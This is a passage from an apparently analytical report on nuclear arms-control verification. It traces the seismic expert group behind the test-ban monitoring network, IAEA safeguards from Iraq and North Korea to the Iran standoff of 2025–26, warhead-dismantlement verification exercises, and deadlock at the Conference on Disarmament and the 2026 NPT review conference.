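Experts continued to meet occasionally in Geneva. After a meeting in July 1973, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, concluded that such meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025). Rodolfo Console, an Italian seismologist, attended the 1973 meeting and was later a member of the group. Sweden proposed the group in the spring of 1976, and the CD's predecessor agreed to it on 22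 July. Sixteen countries sent experts to the first session two weeks later. The Soviet Union and Britain did not, but both had joined by the following summer.

Under its first mandate, the group had to specify a network of stations, a way of sending their data, and centres to process it. The group reported in March 1978, received a second mandate that year and a third in August 1979. It was still working under the third mandate twelve years later. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the group until he died in 1982, and Dahlman then chaired it until its work ended.

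The 1978 design divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short summary of each tremor a station detected, including its arrival time, strength and main frequency. Analysts read these values off paper recordings and sent them by telex through the World Meteorological Organization's network, which already linked weather services around the world. Level II was the full recording of the waveform, which took up far more space. Stations would send it only on request, for events that looked interesting.

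The group's full title referred to measures "to detect and identify seismic events", but the group did little work on identification. According to a report on its second test (Conference on Disarmament, 1991), it had "not yet" addressed the topic, although identification was "of crucial importance" to states checking a treaty. Avoiding the topic probably helped the group to last, because identification had divided the experts of 1958. Seismologists from hostile countries could agree on a data format without agreeing on whether a particular tremor came from a bomb.

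### Three worldwide tests

The group tested its designs by running them. The figures below come from *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian seismic centre by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who all worked there, and from NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996).

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October to December 1984 | April to June 1991 | January 1995 to early 2000 |
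| Countries | 37 | 34 | 45 after a year, 60 by the end |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 127 after a year, 133 by the end |
| Data | Level I | Levels I and II | Continuous waveforms from the main stations, others on request |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington | The same three and Canberra | Arlington |

The first test showed that countries could exchange the summaries, but also that their equipment and procedures needed to be more alike. The next step was to exchange waveforms, but the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to move slowly. In July 1986 the Soviet ambassador to the CD, the same Viktor Israelyan who later taught negotiation with William Potter, suddenly proposed much wider use of waveform data. Soviet experts, who had not attended technical workshops outside Geneva for many years, began to travel. Viktor Mikhailov, a future Russian minister of atomic energy, visited NORSAR in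 May 1987 and, according to a Norwegian diplomat, told his colleagues in Russian that what he saw was "amazing".

Mikhailov was looking at NORESS, a new kind of station with 25 seismometers in an area about three kilometres across. Because a wave reaches each instrument at a slightly different moment, a computer can work out which direction it came from. The delay between the fast and slow waves from the same event gives the distance. A single station could therefore roughly locate a tremor up to about 3,000 kilometres away. An experimental version with only six seismometers gave locations that typically differed by 30 kilometres from those of the whole Nordic network, whose uncertainty was between 10 and 30 kilometres. Finland and Germany soon built similar stations.

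The second test, in 1991, covered 42 days of data and raised many concerns for the group. National centres sent about 500 megabytes, or 12 megabytes a day. Fewer than 2 per cent of the messages contained format errors, but about 20 per cent of the reported signals arrived after the deadline, and the data centres received more than 3,000 duplicate messages. More than half of the signals could not be matched to any event. Although the four data centres used the same data, only about 40 per cent of the events in the final lists were reported by all four. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the network recorded many European quarry blasts and provided much less information about Africa and South America.

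Because the centres had disagreed, the group concluded that a real system should have only one. The system also needed a better way to match signals to events. Older software started from a trial location and tried different combinations of signals. In 1989, Ringdal and Tormod Kværna had developed another method, which lays a grid of points over the map and calculates when a tremor from each point would reach each station. If enough stations recorded signals at the times calculated for a point, the computer registers an event there. The third test used a version of this method for the whole globe.

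That test was much closer to a permanent service. About 50 full-time staff worked at the data centre in Arlington, Virginia, which cost the United States an estimated $30 million a year. In about five years they published bulletins containing 99,212 events, by Console's count, or more than 50 a day. Ringdal wrote in NORSAR's review of the first year that the network performed as theory predicted where it had enough stations. But coverage was still uneven, and recruiting countries had been "more difficult" and taken "much more time than expected". Many joined only after another government helped them with money or equipment.

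### What the treaty took over

In December 1993, the CD decided to take the work of the Group of Scientific Experts into account in negotiating the test ban, and negotiations began the next month. A separate group of experts, many of them from the Group of Scientific Experts, designed the treaty's International Monitoring System. Its list of 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, consisted largely of stations that took part in the third test. This second group also proposed the auxiliary stations, which send data on request, and the negotiators settled on 120 after small changes. The treaty's single data centre in Vienna initially used the Arlington software.

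The system has three other networks: 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and, in some cases, gases, 60 that detect very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere, and 11 that detect the sound of explosions in the oceans. These and the 170 seismic stations add up to 321 stations, and 16 laboratories bring the total to 337 facilities.

States had little shared experience with these other methods, so the experts had to work out during the negotiations what each one could do. This weakens the idea that a technology needs twenty years of joint testing before states will accept it in a treaty. The negotiators did reject a satellite system, partly because few countries knew much about it and partly because of its price.

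The treaty settled the old dispute over inspections by leaving each decision to a vote. A state that suspects a test can request an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres, and at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must agree. Inspections are therefore not automatic, although the West had wanted them to be in 1958, and no single state can veto one. The data centre locates events and filters out those that look natural, but member states judge for themselves whether anyone has broken the treaty. Ringdal and colleagues note that this could be difficult for developing countries without their own seismologists.

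An episode from 1979 shows why someone has to examine the data closely. PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, writes that when researchers compared NORSAR's recordings with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War, "NORSAR had them all", but Ringdal and colleagues describe one explosion that NORSAR detected but did not report. In June 1992 the newspaper Izvestiya revealed that Soviet scientists had set off an explosion of a third of a kiloton next to a Ukrainian coal mine in September 1979, to see if it would clear the mine of methane. No published list of earthquakes or explosions included it. NORSAR's staff searched their old automatic records and found that the computer had detected the explosion but placed it several hundred kilometres away, near Crimea. An analyst had left it out of the bulletin because he or she thought the signal was too poor.

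### Did the treaty need the science, or the end of the Cold War?

Dahlman and other former leaders of the group have named several conditions for its success. Scientists and institutes in many countries were strongly committed and contributed large resources. The group's official place in the CD connected it to politics and gave it a framework for organising worldwide tests. Governments gave it long mandates and let it choose its leaders and manage its own work.

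The group's experience makes a good case for long mandates. The CD had to fill every post in the treaty negotiations again each calendar year, whereas the group had two chairmen and one scientific secretary in two decades. This continuity helped members plan a test, run it, study its faults and correct them in the next one. Ringdal and colleagues also mention the trust that grew among the members, and say that the group settled most questions about the third test easily.

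The claim about resources needs some qualification. Many countries contributed stations, but the United States paid for the Arlington centre and many of its communication links, and had also paid for much of the Norwegian equipment. Without US funding, the third test might have been much smaller. The group's freedom to run itself was also limited, since its members could not exchange waveforms on a large scale until Moscow was ready.

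Although the group had its official place, a long mandate and its own leadership by 1980, the treaty came only in 1996. These conditions can help explain why the design was good, but not when governments adopted it. Dahlman and his colleagues are also judging their own work, and from only one such group. Others have nevertheless taken it as a model. The European Leadership Network's *The politics of nuclear disarmament verification* (2024) reports that the UN's First Committee voted that year to ask states for their views on a similar group for verifying nuclear disarmament.

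The timing of the treaty strongly suggests a political cause. Seismologists had largely met the American demands of 1963 by the end of that decade, but talks between Washington, London and Moscow from 1976 to 1979 produced no treaty. The Soviet position changed in 1986, after Gorbachev came to power, and no discovery in seismology explains the change. Moscow announced a halt to testing in 1990, and Washington and London followed in 1992. The CD agreed to negotiate only after that. Ringdal and colleagues write of a "window of political opportunity".

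Seismic research also removed some reasons for distrust. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and for years some Americans suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The formulas in the table above show how easily this suspicion could arise. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would register at about magnitude 6.1, which the Nevada formula would convert to a yield of about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. The error arises because the old, stable rock under the Soviet site transmits seismic waves more efficiently than the younger rock under Nevada.

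Researchers at NORSAR helped to settle the argument over yields by measuring a different wave, called Lg, which travels through the Earth's crust and gave more reliable estimates. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured an explosion at the other's test site. NORSAR's reading of the Soviet explosion was consistent with the limit, and the argument died down. But scientists could not have made this check unless the two governments had allowed foreign instruments on a Soviet test site.

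The end of the Cold War probably made the test ban treaty possible, and the group's work probably made the biggest difference once governments wanted a treaty, by helping them finish it quickly. The CD spent twelve years negotiating the ban on chemical weapons but finished the test ban text in about two and a half, although the comparison is rough because most of the chemical talks took place during the Cold War. The negotiators of 1994 had a working data centre and a list of tested stations to start from. If they had needed to design the seismic network from nothing, they might well have still been arguing when France and China finished their last tests in 1996 and the political mood changed.

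The 44 states that must ratify the treaty are the CD members that had nuclear reactors when the talks ended. Using this criterion let negotiators avoid arguing over each country by name. Eight of the 44 had not ratified by November 2021, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Because the treaty is not yet in force, the organisation in Vienna remains a preparatory commission. CTBTO (2026) describes the commission's task as getting the verification system ready for when the treaty takes effect.

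Most of that system already works. It has about 300 stations, according to NORSAR (2025), and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. It also supplied data on the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the 2011 Fukushima accident. On-site inspections, however, can begin only when the treaty enters into force. Until then, a government that suspects a secret test has to rely on data from the network and from its own satellites and instruments.

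## What did inspectors learn from missed weapons programmes and from rehearsals?

The IAEA has long had the right to send inspectors into a country, which the test-ban organisation does not yet have. Its inspectors have worked under the NPT since the early 1970s, and for the first twenty years they mainly checked what governments had chosen to declare. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they visited twice a year, and the agency changed its methods as a result. Since 2007 several governments have also tried to learn without such a failure, by rehearsing nuclear warhead inspections that no treaty yet provides for.

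### Counting plutonium

A state that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Safeguards work much like an audit. Each plant keeps accounts of its material, the government sends them to the IAEA in Vienna, and inspectors check them against the material on site. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a storage area between visits.

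Inspectors use the "significant quantity" to judge how large a loss of nuclear material matters. The IAEA defines it as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month.

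Inspectors can't count the contents of a reprocessing plant the way they count fuel rods, because the used fuel dissolves in acid and the plutonium flows through kilometres of pipe. Instead, the operator adds what came in to the opening stock, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what is left. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is almost never zero, because every measurement has an error.

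Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, revisits a calculation that Marvin Miller of MIT published in 1990 for a large plant planned at Rokkasho in Japan. Miller's figures imply that about 7,500 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant each year, so a measurement error of 1 per cent would be 75 kg. Inspectors wanted no more than a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, so they would have to ignore any shortfall below 1.645 × 75, or about 123 kg. But they would detect a theft of exactly 123 kg only half the time, because the measured loss is as likely to be too low as too high. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the theft would have to be another 123 kg larger, which brings the total to about 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

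Checking more often helps. The same calculation for one week's flow, about 145 kg, gives a threshold of just under 5 kg. But a full inventory takes about a week, so the operator has to estimate what is in the pipes while the plant is running. And someone who removed 155 grams a week would stay far below the weekly threshold and have 8 kg after a year.

Real plants have had trouble of this kind. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the accounts were short by about 69 kg. The instrument for measuring the powder in place had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or about 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The operator resisted cutting the equipment open until a Washington pressure group published the discrepancy. The operator then spent $100 million and more than two years getting the figure below 10 kg. In 2003 Japan admitted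 that a reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than it should have received. Japan later attributed all but 59 kg of this to waste and radioactive decay.

The IAEA accepted that the plant had not measured its waste properly, but its director said the agency "remains confident" that nobody had diverted any material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (2003). The agency was probably right, but its confidence depended on seals, cameras and a government that let inspectors in, as well as on the accounts. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of the plutonium industry, quotes the designers of the Rokkasho safeguards as calling "open and full cooperation" the most important factor in the safeguards' success, but a state that meant to cheat would not cooperate in this way.

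### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the NPT. Inspectors regularly checked the fuel of its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and the accounts of declared material balanced. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then dropped as wasteful. Iraq was also building full-size plants elsewhere. Inspectors had routine access only to agreed points in declared plants, and they did not ask to see the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

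After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its programme and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In June 1991 one team photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September another team found papers on weapon design, and Iraqi officials kept the team in a Baghdad car park for four days to try to get the documents back.

Inspectors learned more in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and Iraq admitted to a crash programme. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had planned to extract the highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and make one bomb before inspectors could do much to stop it. Allied bombing interrupted the work. So even the declared material had been less safe than the balanced material accounts suggested.

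The agency had broader legal powers than it used. A comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, whether or not the state has declared it, and lets the agency ask for a "special inspection" when routine visits are not enough. The agency had never used this power to look for a hidden plant. In February 1992 the Board of Governors confirmed that it could. The Board also changed a rule called Code 3.1, which had required states to submit the design of a new plant only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. It now asked for the design as soon as a government decided to build.

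North Korea soon tested the inspectors' new attitude. In 1992 it declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and took samples of waste. Plutonium-241 slowly turns into americium-241, and reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows how long ago the reprocessing took place. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in different years. The waste also didn't match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors, so there had to be more plutonium somewhere, but they could not tell whether it was grams or kilograms.

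American satellite photographs suggested that two undeclared buildings held the missing waste. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The chemical analysis had worked very well, but the agency's legal right to inspect did not get inspectors into the buildings, because the Board could only report the refusal to the Security Council. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

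### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the agency started a reform called Programme 93+2, named for the two years it was meant to take. According to the IAEA's glossary, the aim was to verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. A declaration is correct if everything on the list is where the state says it is, and complete if nothing is missing from the list. This was simple learning in Nye's sense, because governments adopted a better means to a goal they already had, but it changed the inspectors' job, since they now had to look for what a state had left out as well as check what it had declared.

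The agency could make some of the changes under its existing agreements, and the most useful of these was environmental sampling. An inspector wipes a wall or a machine with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for uranium particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Enrichment plants release such particles even when staff clean carefully, and the isotopes in one particle can show how enriched the uranium is.

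Other changes needed new legal rights, so in May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol for states to sign.

| | Safeguards before 1991 | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle, the manufacture of centrifuges, and exports of nuclear equipment |
| Where inspectors go | Agreed points in declared plants | Any building on a nuclear site, and other places where they have a question to settle |
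| Notice they give | Usually a day to a week | 24 hours, or two hours if they are already on the site |
| What they can sample | Mainly the material in the accounts | Also dust, soil and water at the places they visit |

The Carnegie Endowment (2012) noted that by 2012 the agency had found past undeclared activities in Egypt, Iran, Libya, South Korea and Syria. This is a better record than before 1991, but inspectors did not make all the discoveries themselves. The protocol worked as intended in South Korea. Soon after it came into force there in 2004, the government reported that some of its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers. Libya gave up its programme after American and British intelligence had penetrated its supply network, and Syria's reactor was revealed only after Israel had bombed it in 2007. The protocol was not in force in Libya or Syria at the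 time.

Signing an Additional Protocol is voluntary. By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 47 states at the end of 2024 that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol. Many have hardly any nuclear material, but the important refusals come from states with nuclear industries or ambitions. Brazil, which enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, argues that its mutual inspections with Argentina take the protocol's place. Argentina has not signed either. Egypt objects to accepting more inspections while Israel stays outside the NPT.

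Brazil's argument has some merit, because Argentine inspectors have good reason to look closely. But the two countries' inspectors mainly check declared material, the limitation that Iraq exposed. A state with a protocol may also still not satisfy the agency. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137 states with both agreements.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

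Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, and again from 2016 to February 2021 under its nuclear deal with six powers. During the second period, inspectors used their wider access to visit three places Iran had not declared and found man-made uranium particles at each, as the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, told the Board in June 2025. The methods of the 1990s had therefore worked as intended. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

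Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors. In September 2025 Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspectors would return, and by November they had visited many of the plants the attacks had not hit. When the Board passed a resolution criticising Iran on 20 November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. It still allowed some visits to undamaged plants until 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again and inspections stopped.

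Inspectors have not seen any of the bombed plants since June 2025, so they have lost what they call continuity of knowledge. While seals and cameras are in place, an inspector who measured a container last month knows what is in it today. Once that continuity is lost, inspectors have to find the container and measure it again. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the bombing began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for a year and a half.

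Satellite pictures are a poor substitute for inspections. In February 2026 the IAEA noticed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance of a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but it could not tell what they were carrying. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, the day the bombing started, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, as Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Under the revised Code 3.1, which Iran stopped applying in 2021, the agency should have received the plant's design when Iran decided to build it.

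Iran blames the attacks for the impasse over monitoring. The Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) that Iran told the agency in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the agency to protect Iran's secrets. Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Iran's ambassador said holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect.

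The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that there was no technical obstacle to the inspectors' return and that Iran was "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran let inspectors into its undamaged power station at Bushehr in June and September 2026, so it can evidently arrange visits when it chooses to.

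Both sides have a point. Iran had been restricting inspectors since 2021, long before the bombing. But the bombing ended the inspections that remained and gave Iran a plausible reason to hide what had survived. It also gave other governments a reason to fear that the locations they declare will be attacked, even though the attacks on Iran may not have relied on inspection data. The reforms of the 1990s were based on the assumption that the main difficulty was finding hidden material. In Iran, inspectors lost track of material they had already found, and neither better sampling nor a stronger protocol would get them into a tunnel if the government refuses entry. In June 2026 the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution demanding access without delay, but that hasn't got them in either.

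### Is it really a warhead?

No treaty has required inspectors to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead. American and Russian agreements limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which are large enough to count from space or in a hangar. Under New START, inspectors could count the covered objects on top of a missile and use a detector to check that an object declared non-nuclear emitted no neutrons. If states ever agree to destroy warheads, inspectors will have to confirm that the object entering the dismantling room is a real weapon and not a steel drum with some plutonium in it.

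The obvious way to verify a warhead is to measure its radiation. In July 1989 American scientists, with the help of Evgeny Velikhov and his colleagues, held a detector against a Soviet cruise missile on a warship in the Black Sea and detected gamma rays from both uranium-235 and plutonium. A good detector can reveal much more, including the grade of the plutonium and clues to its mass and to the layers around it. No military wants a rival to have this information. The NPT also forbids nuclear powers to help others make weapons, so an inspector from a non-nuclear state such as Norway or Brazil must not learn the design even if the owner doesn't mind.

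An information barrier is a way around this. The detector and a small computer sit in a closed box. The computer checks the reading against agreed criteria, for instance that plutonium is present, is weapons-grade and exceeds a certain mass. The inspector sees only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002 in a project called the Trilateral Initiative, and demonstrated prototypes. They ended the project without using the systems on any weapon material under an agreement.

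Both sides also need to trust the box. The inspector may suspect that a box built by the warhead's owner has a hidden switch that turns the light green, while the owner may suspect that one built by the inspector has a hidden memory that records the measurement. The owner will not let the box leave after a measurement, so the inspector can't take it apart to check. One remedy is for the two sides to build several identical boxes together from simple parts. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. If the owner has rigged one box in ten, the inspector will usually dismantle a sound box and miss the rigged one, but will usually pick a sound box for the measurement too.

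In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check a warhead without measuring its secret design. Neutrons pass through the warhead into a row of detectors that the owner has secretly preloaded with counts. Suppose a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through at one spot and 700 at another. The owner loads 700 counts into the first detector and 300 into the second, so both show 1,000 after the measurement. With a fake, some detectors would show more or less than 1,000. The inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on the object being inspected and which on a reference warhead, so the owner can't load one set to suit a fake. The inspector learns only that the two objects match. Somebody still has to establish that the reference is genuine, perhaps by choosing it from a missile on duty.

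### The exercises

Britain and Norway began working on these problems in 2007. In their main exercise, held in Norway in 2009, they swapped roles. Norwegians played a nuclear-armed country called Torland, and British experts played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the warhead's plutonium, so nobody handled anything secret. The inspectors followed the mock weapon through dismantlement with seals, cameras and radiation detectors, while their hosts kept them away from anything Torland's safety and security rules protected.

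Britain and Norway found that inspectors could follow an object through dismantlement without seeing inside it. Inspectors could not establish that the object had been a warhead to start with, so the two countries also built a joint information barrier. The British participants also learned what it was like to be refused access, which people from a nuclear weapons establishment had rarely experienced. The United States and Sweden later joined them, and in 2017 the four countries held an exercise at a British air base.

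In 2014 the American government and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private foundation in Washington, launched a larger effort, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. More than 25 countries have taken part. Members divided what happens to a retired warhead into 14 steps, from its removal from a missile to the disposal of its material, and worked out what an inspector would need at each. In the first phase they concluded that inspectors from many countries could monitor dismantlement without learning weapon secrets, though hard technical problems remained. In 2019 Germany and France tested some of the procedures at a research centre in Jülich, and teams in Belgium tried out detectors on plutonium reactor fuel. Russia, which has the largest arsenal, and China, whose arsenal is growing fastest, observed some early meetings but then stayed away, so they have learned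 little from the later work.

Russia and China did take part in the UN's discussions. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 175 to 0 to set up a group of governmental experts on disarmament verification, according to *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) by VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in checking treaties. The group's 25 members came from all five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, from India and Pakistan, and from states without nuclear weapons. In their 2019 report, adopted by consensus, they concluded that verification is essential to disarmament, that each treaty will need its own arrangements, and that states without nuclear weapons can contribute as long as sensitive information is protected. A second group reported in 2023. Like the first, it produced agreed language but no new measurements. It discussed a standing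 body of scientists and a fund to train experts from poorer countries, but left governments to decide whether to create them.

### Practice or postponement

Some supporters of the 2017 ban treaty suspect that these exercises are a substitute for disarmament. A nuclear power can report them at every NPT conference as evidence of good faith, and can always say that verification is not ready. History lends this suspicion some support. In the 1990s the United States and Russia each took apart thousands of warheads without letting the other confirm it, so a lack of verification technology did not stop them when they wanted to disarm. In 2021, after more than a decade of exercises, Britain announced that it would raise the ceiling on its stockpile.

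People who run inspection exercises argue that skills take years to build and disappear quickly. They point to the seismologists, who had a tested network ready when governments finally wanted a test ban. The 33 researchers, diplomats and officials VERTIC consulted at workshops in Vienna and Pretoria agreed that joint research is useful while political conditions are bad. However, people who accept an invitation to such a workshop are likely to think so, and VERTIC has Norwegian government funding. The argument has grown stronger since then because American and Russian inspections are at a standstill, and exercises are now among the few places where younger experts can practise.

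The exercises also cost very little compared with the weapons, and nobody has shown that a government would have disarmed faster without them. It seems more likely that the same governments would have done nothing in either field. The objection applies most strongly to a government that demands perfect verification before it will start talks, because no system will ever provide that, and even the safeguards at Rokkasho could not.

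The case for rehearsal is weaker on how much inspectors can learn from it. Seismologists had real signals from earthquakes every day, including from countries that did not cooperate. Warhead inspectors have mostly practised on cobalt and reactor fuel, with a friendly host. They have also concentrated on what the host has declared, much as safeguards inspectors did before 1991. A country with 200 warheads could let inspectors watch it dismantle 180 while hiding the other 20 in a bunker. Inspectors would need production records going back decades to find those 20. South Africa opened such records to the IAEA in 1993, after it had destroyed its six bombs, and the agency reconstructed most of the programme's history. But South Africa wanted the inspectors to succeed. An exercise closer to the Iraqi case would let the host hide a few warheads before the visit to test whether inspectors noticed.

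## Why do forums fail to learn or draw opposite lessons?

Diplomats rarely get clear feedback on their mistakes. An inspection team that overlooks a hidden warhead in an exercise can find out afterwards what it did wrong, but when a conference fails, each delegation goes home with its own account of why, and the next attempt may be five years away. In some forums the members cannot agree to start work, so they have no results to learn from. In others, governments study the same events and reach opposite conclusions, or learn mainly how to gain an advantage over one another. People also retire and take what they learned with them.

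### Thirty years without a treaty

The Conference on Disarmament (CD) has not negotiated a treaty since 1996. At its last meeting of 2013, Myanmar's foreign minister expressed disappointment at a 17th consecutive year of stalemate (Irsten 2013, *Adoption of the 2013 annual report*). By that count, 2026 was the 30th year of stalemate.

Members twice agreed to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material, but neither agreement lasted. In August 1998, a few months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, members set up a negotiating committee, which met for a few weeks, but they failed to renew it the next year. In May 2009 they agreed on a full programme of work that included these talks, but Pakistan objected to the arrangements for carrying it out, and the programme lapsed when the session ended.

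Pakistan argued that India already had more fissile material, so a treaty banning new production would make the gap permanent. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters had also exempted India from their rule against supplying states outside the NPT. This let India import fuel for its power stations and save its own uranium for weapons. Further discussion was unlikely to change Pakistan's position, because its officials understood well what the treaty would do.

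A proposal can also fail without any formal objection. In June 2013 Iran's ambassador, then president of the Conference on Disarmament, tabled a simplified programme of work but chose not to put it to a decision because some members did not accept it. Dalbert's *No action on CD/1952* reports that no delegation formally opposed it, so its supporters had no stated objection to answer.

In 2025, members of the Conference on Disarmament (CD) held informal meetings on nuclear disarmament, the prevention of nuclear war, outer space and security assurances. The CD's annual report (Conference on Disarmament, 2025) summed up all four sets of talks with the same sentence, about "areas of possible convergence" on possible future work. Members admitted 16 of the 32 outside states that asked to take part that year and could not agree on the others. For 2026, the CD adopted the same eight agenda items.

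In 2024, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told members that something was wrong with a disarmament conference that achieved no real disarmament for years, according to Global Issues' *Deadlock over disarmament ‘not acceptable’* (2024). Tahir Hussain Andrabi of Pakistan, who became the conference's president in August 2026, defended it. In his opening speech, reported in APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026), he pointed out that the conference had negotiated landmark treaties under essentially the same rules, and he compared it to a bus that is not at fault when its passengers cannot agree where to go.

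Andrabi's own country is one of the members in question, but the history partly supports him. Under the same consensus rule, members let the Group of Scientific Experts study how to monitor a test ban long before governments were ready to negotiate one. Since 1996 the CD has created no comparable standing group for fissile material, and the General Assembly had to convene its own experts on the subject in 2014. The rule is therefore only part of the explanation, because members have also not used the time before negotiations for technical study the way earlier members did.

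### What stopped the 2026 review conference

NPT review conferences do negotiate matters of substance, but recent ones have failed at the very end. In 2015 the final dispute was over Arab states' demand for a conference by March 2016 on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the timetable and blamed Egypt and its allies for insisting on it, according to Physics Today's *Nonproliferation treaty talks end in acrimony* (2015). In 2022 Russia rejected language about Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, which Russian forces had occupied.

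Do Hung Viet, the president of the 2026 conference, tried to prevent a third failure by circulating a draft unusually early and keeping it short. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that it shrank from 13 pages to eight as he looked for words everyone could accept. The last day began at midnight with a new version, from which Do had removed the paragraphs on North Korea and nuclear sharing between allies, along with the safety principles for Zaporizhzhia (Elbahtimy, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). Nuclear sharing had become more sensitive since France announced closer nuclear cooperation with eight European partners less than two months before the conference (Sethi and Samudra, 2026).

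One paragraph was still in brackets, which mark text that delegations have not agreed on. It ended with the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected this language and objected that Do had dropped an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's safeguarded plants.

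Do could have put the text to the conference, and either the United States or Iran would then have had to object in public, depending on which version he chose. He withheld it, and later explained that he wanted to stay neutral. The United States proposed adopting only the paragraphs on improving the review process. Japan agreed, but Russia and China refused to accept only part of the package. The parties set the dates of their next meetings, ending with a review conference in 2031, and gave very different explanations of the outcome. The first four explanations in the table come from the United Nations record of the closing session, and the last comes from a statement quoted by Flatoff and Kimball.

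| Who | Why the conference failed | What would have to change, on this view |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Iran, a violator of the treaty, held the other parties hostage | Parties must confront violators |
| Iran | Two nuclear-armed states attacked it and misused the conference to distort the facts | Nuclear-armed states must stop attacking others and disarm |
| Russia | Many delegations came to settle political scores | Delegations must leave other quarrels outside |
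| China | Arms control depends on wider security conditions | Relations between states must improve first |
| Ireland, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa | The nuclear powers showed too little flexibility | The nuclear powers must compromise |

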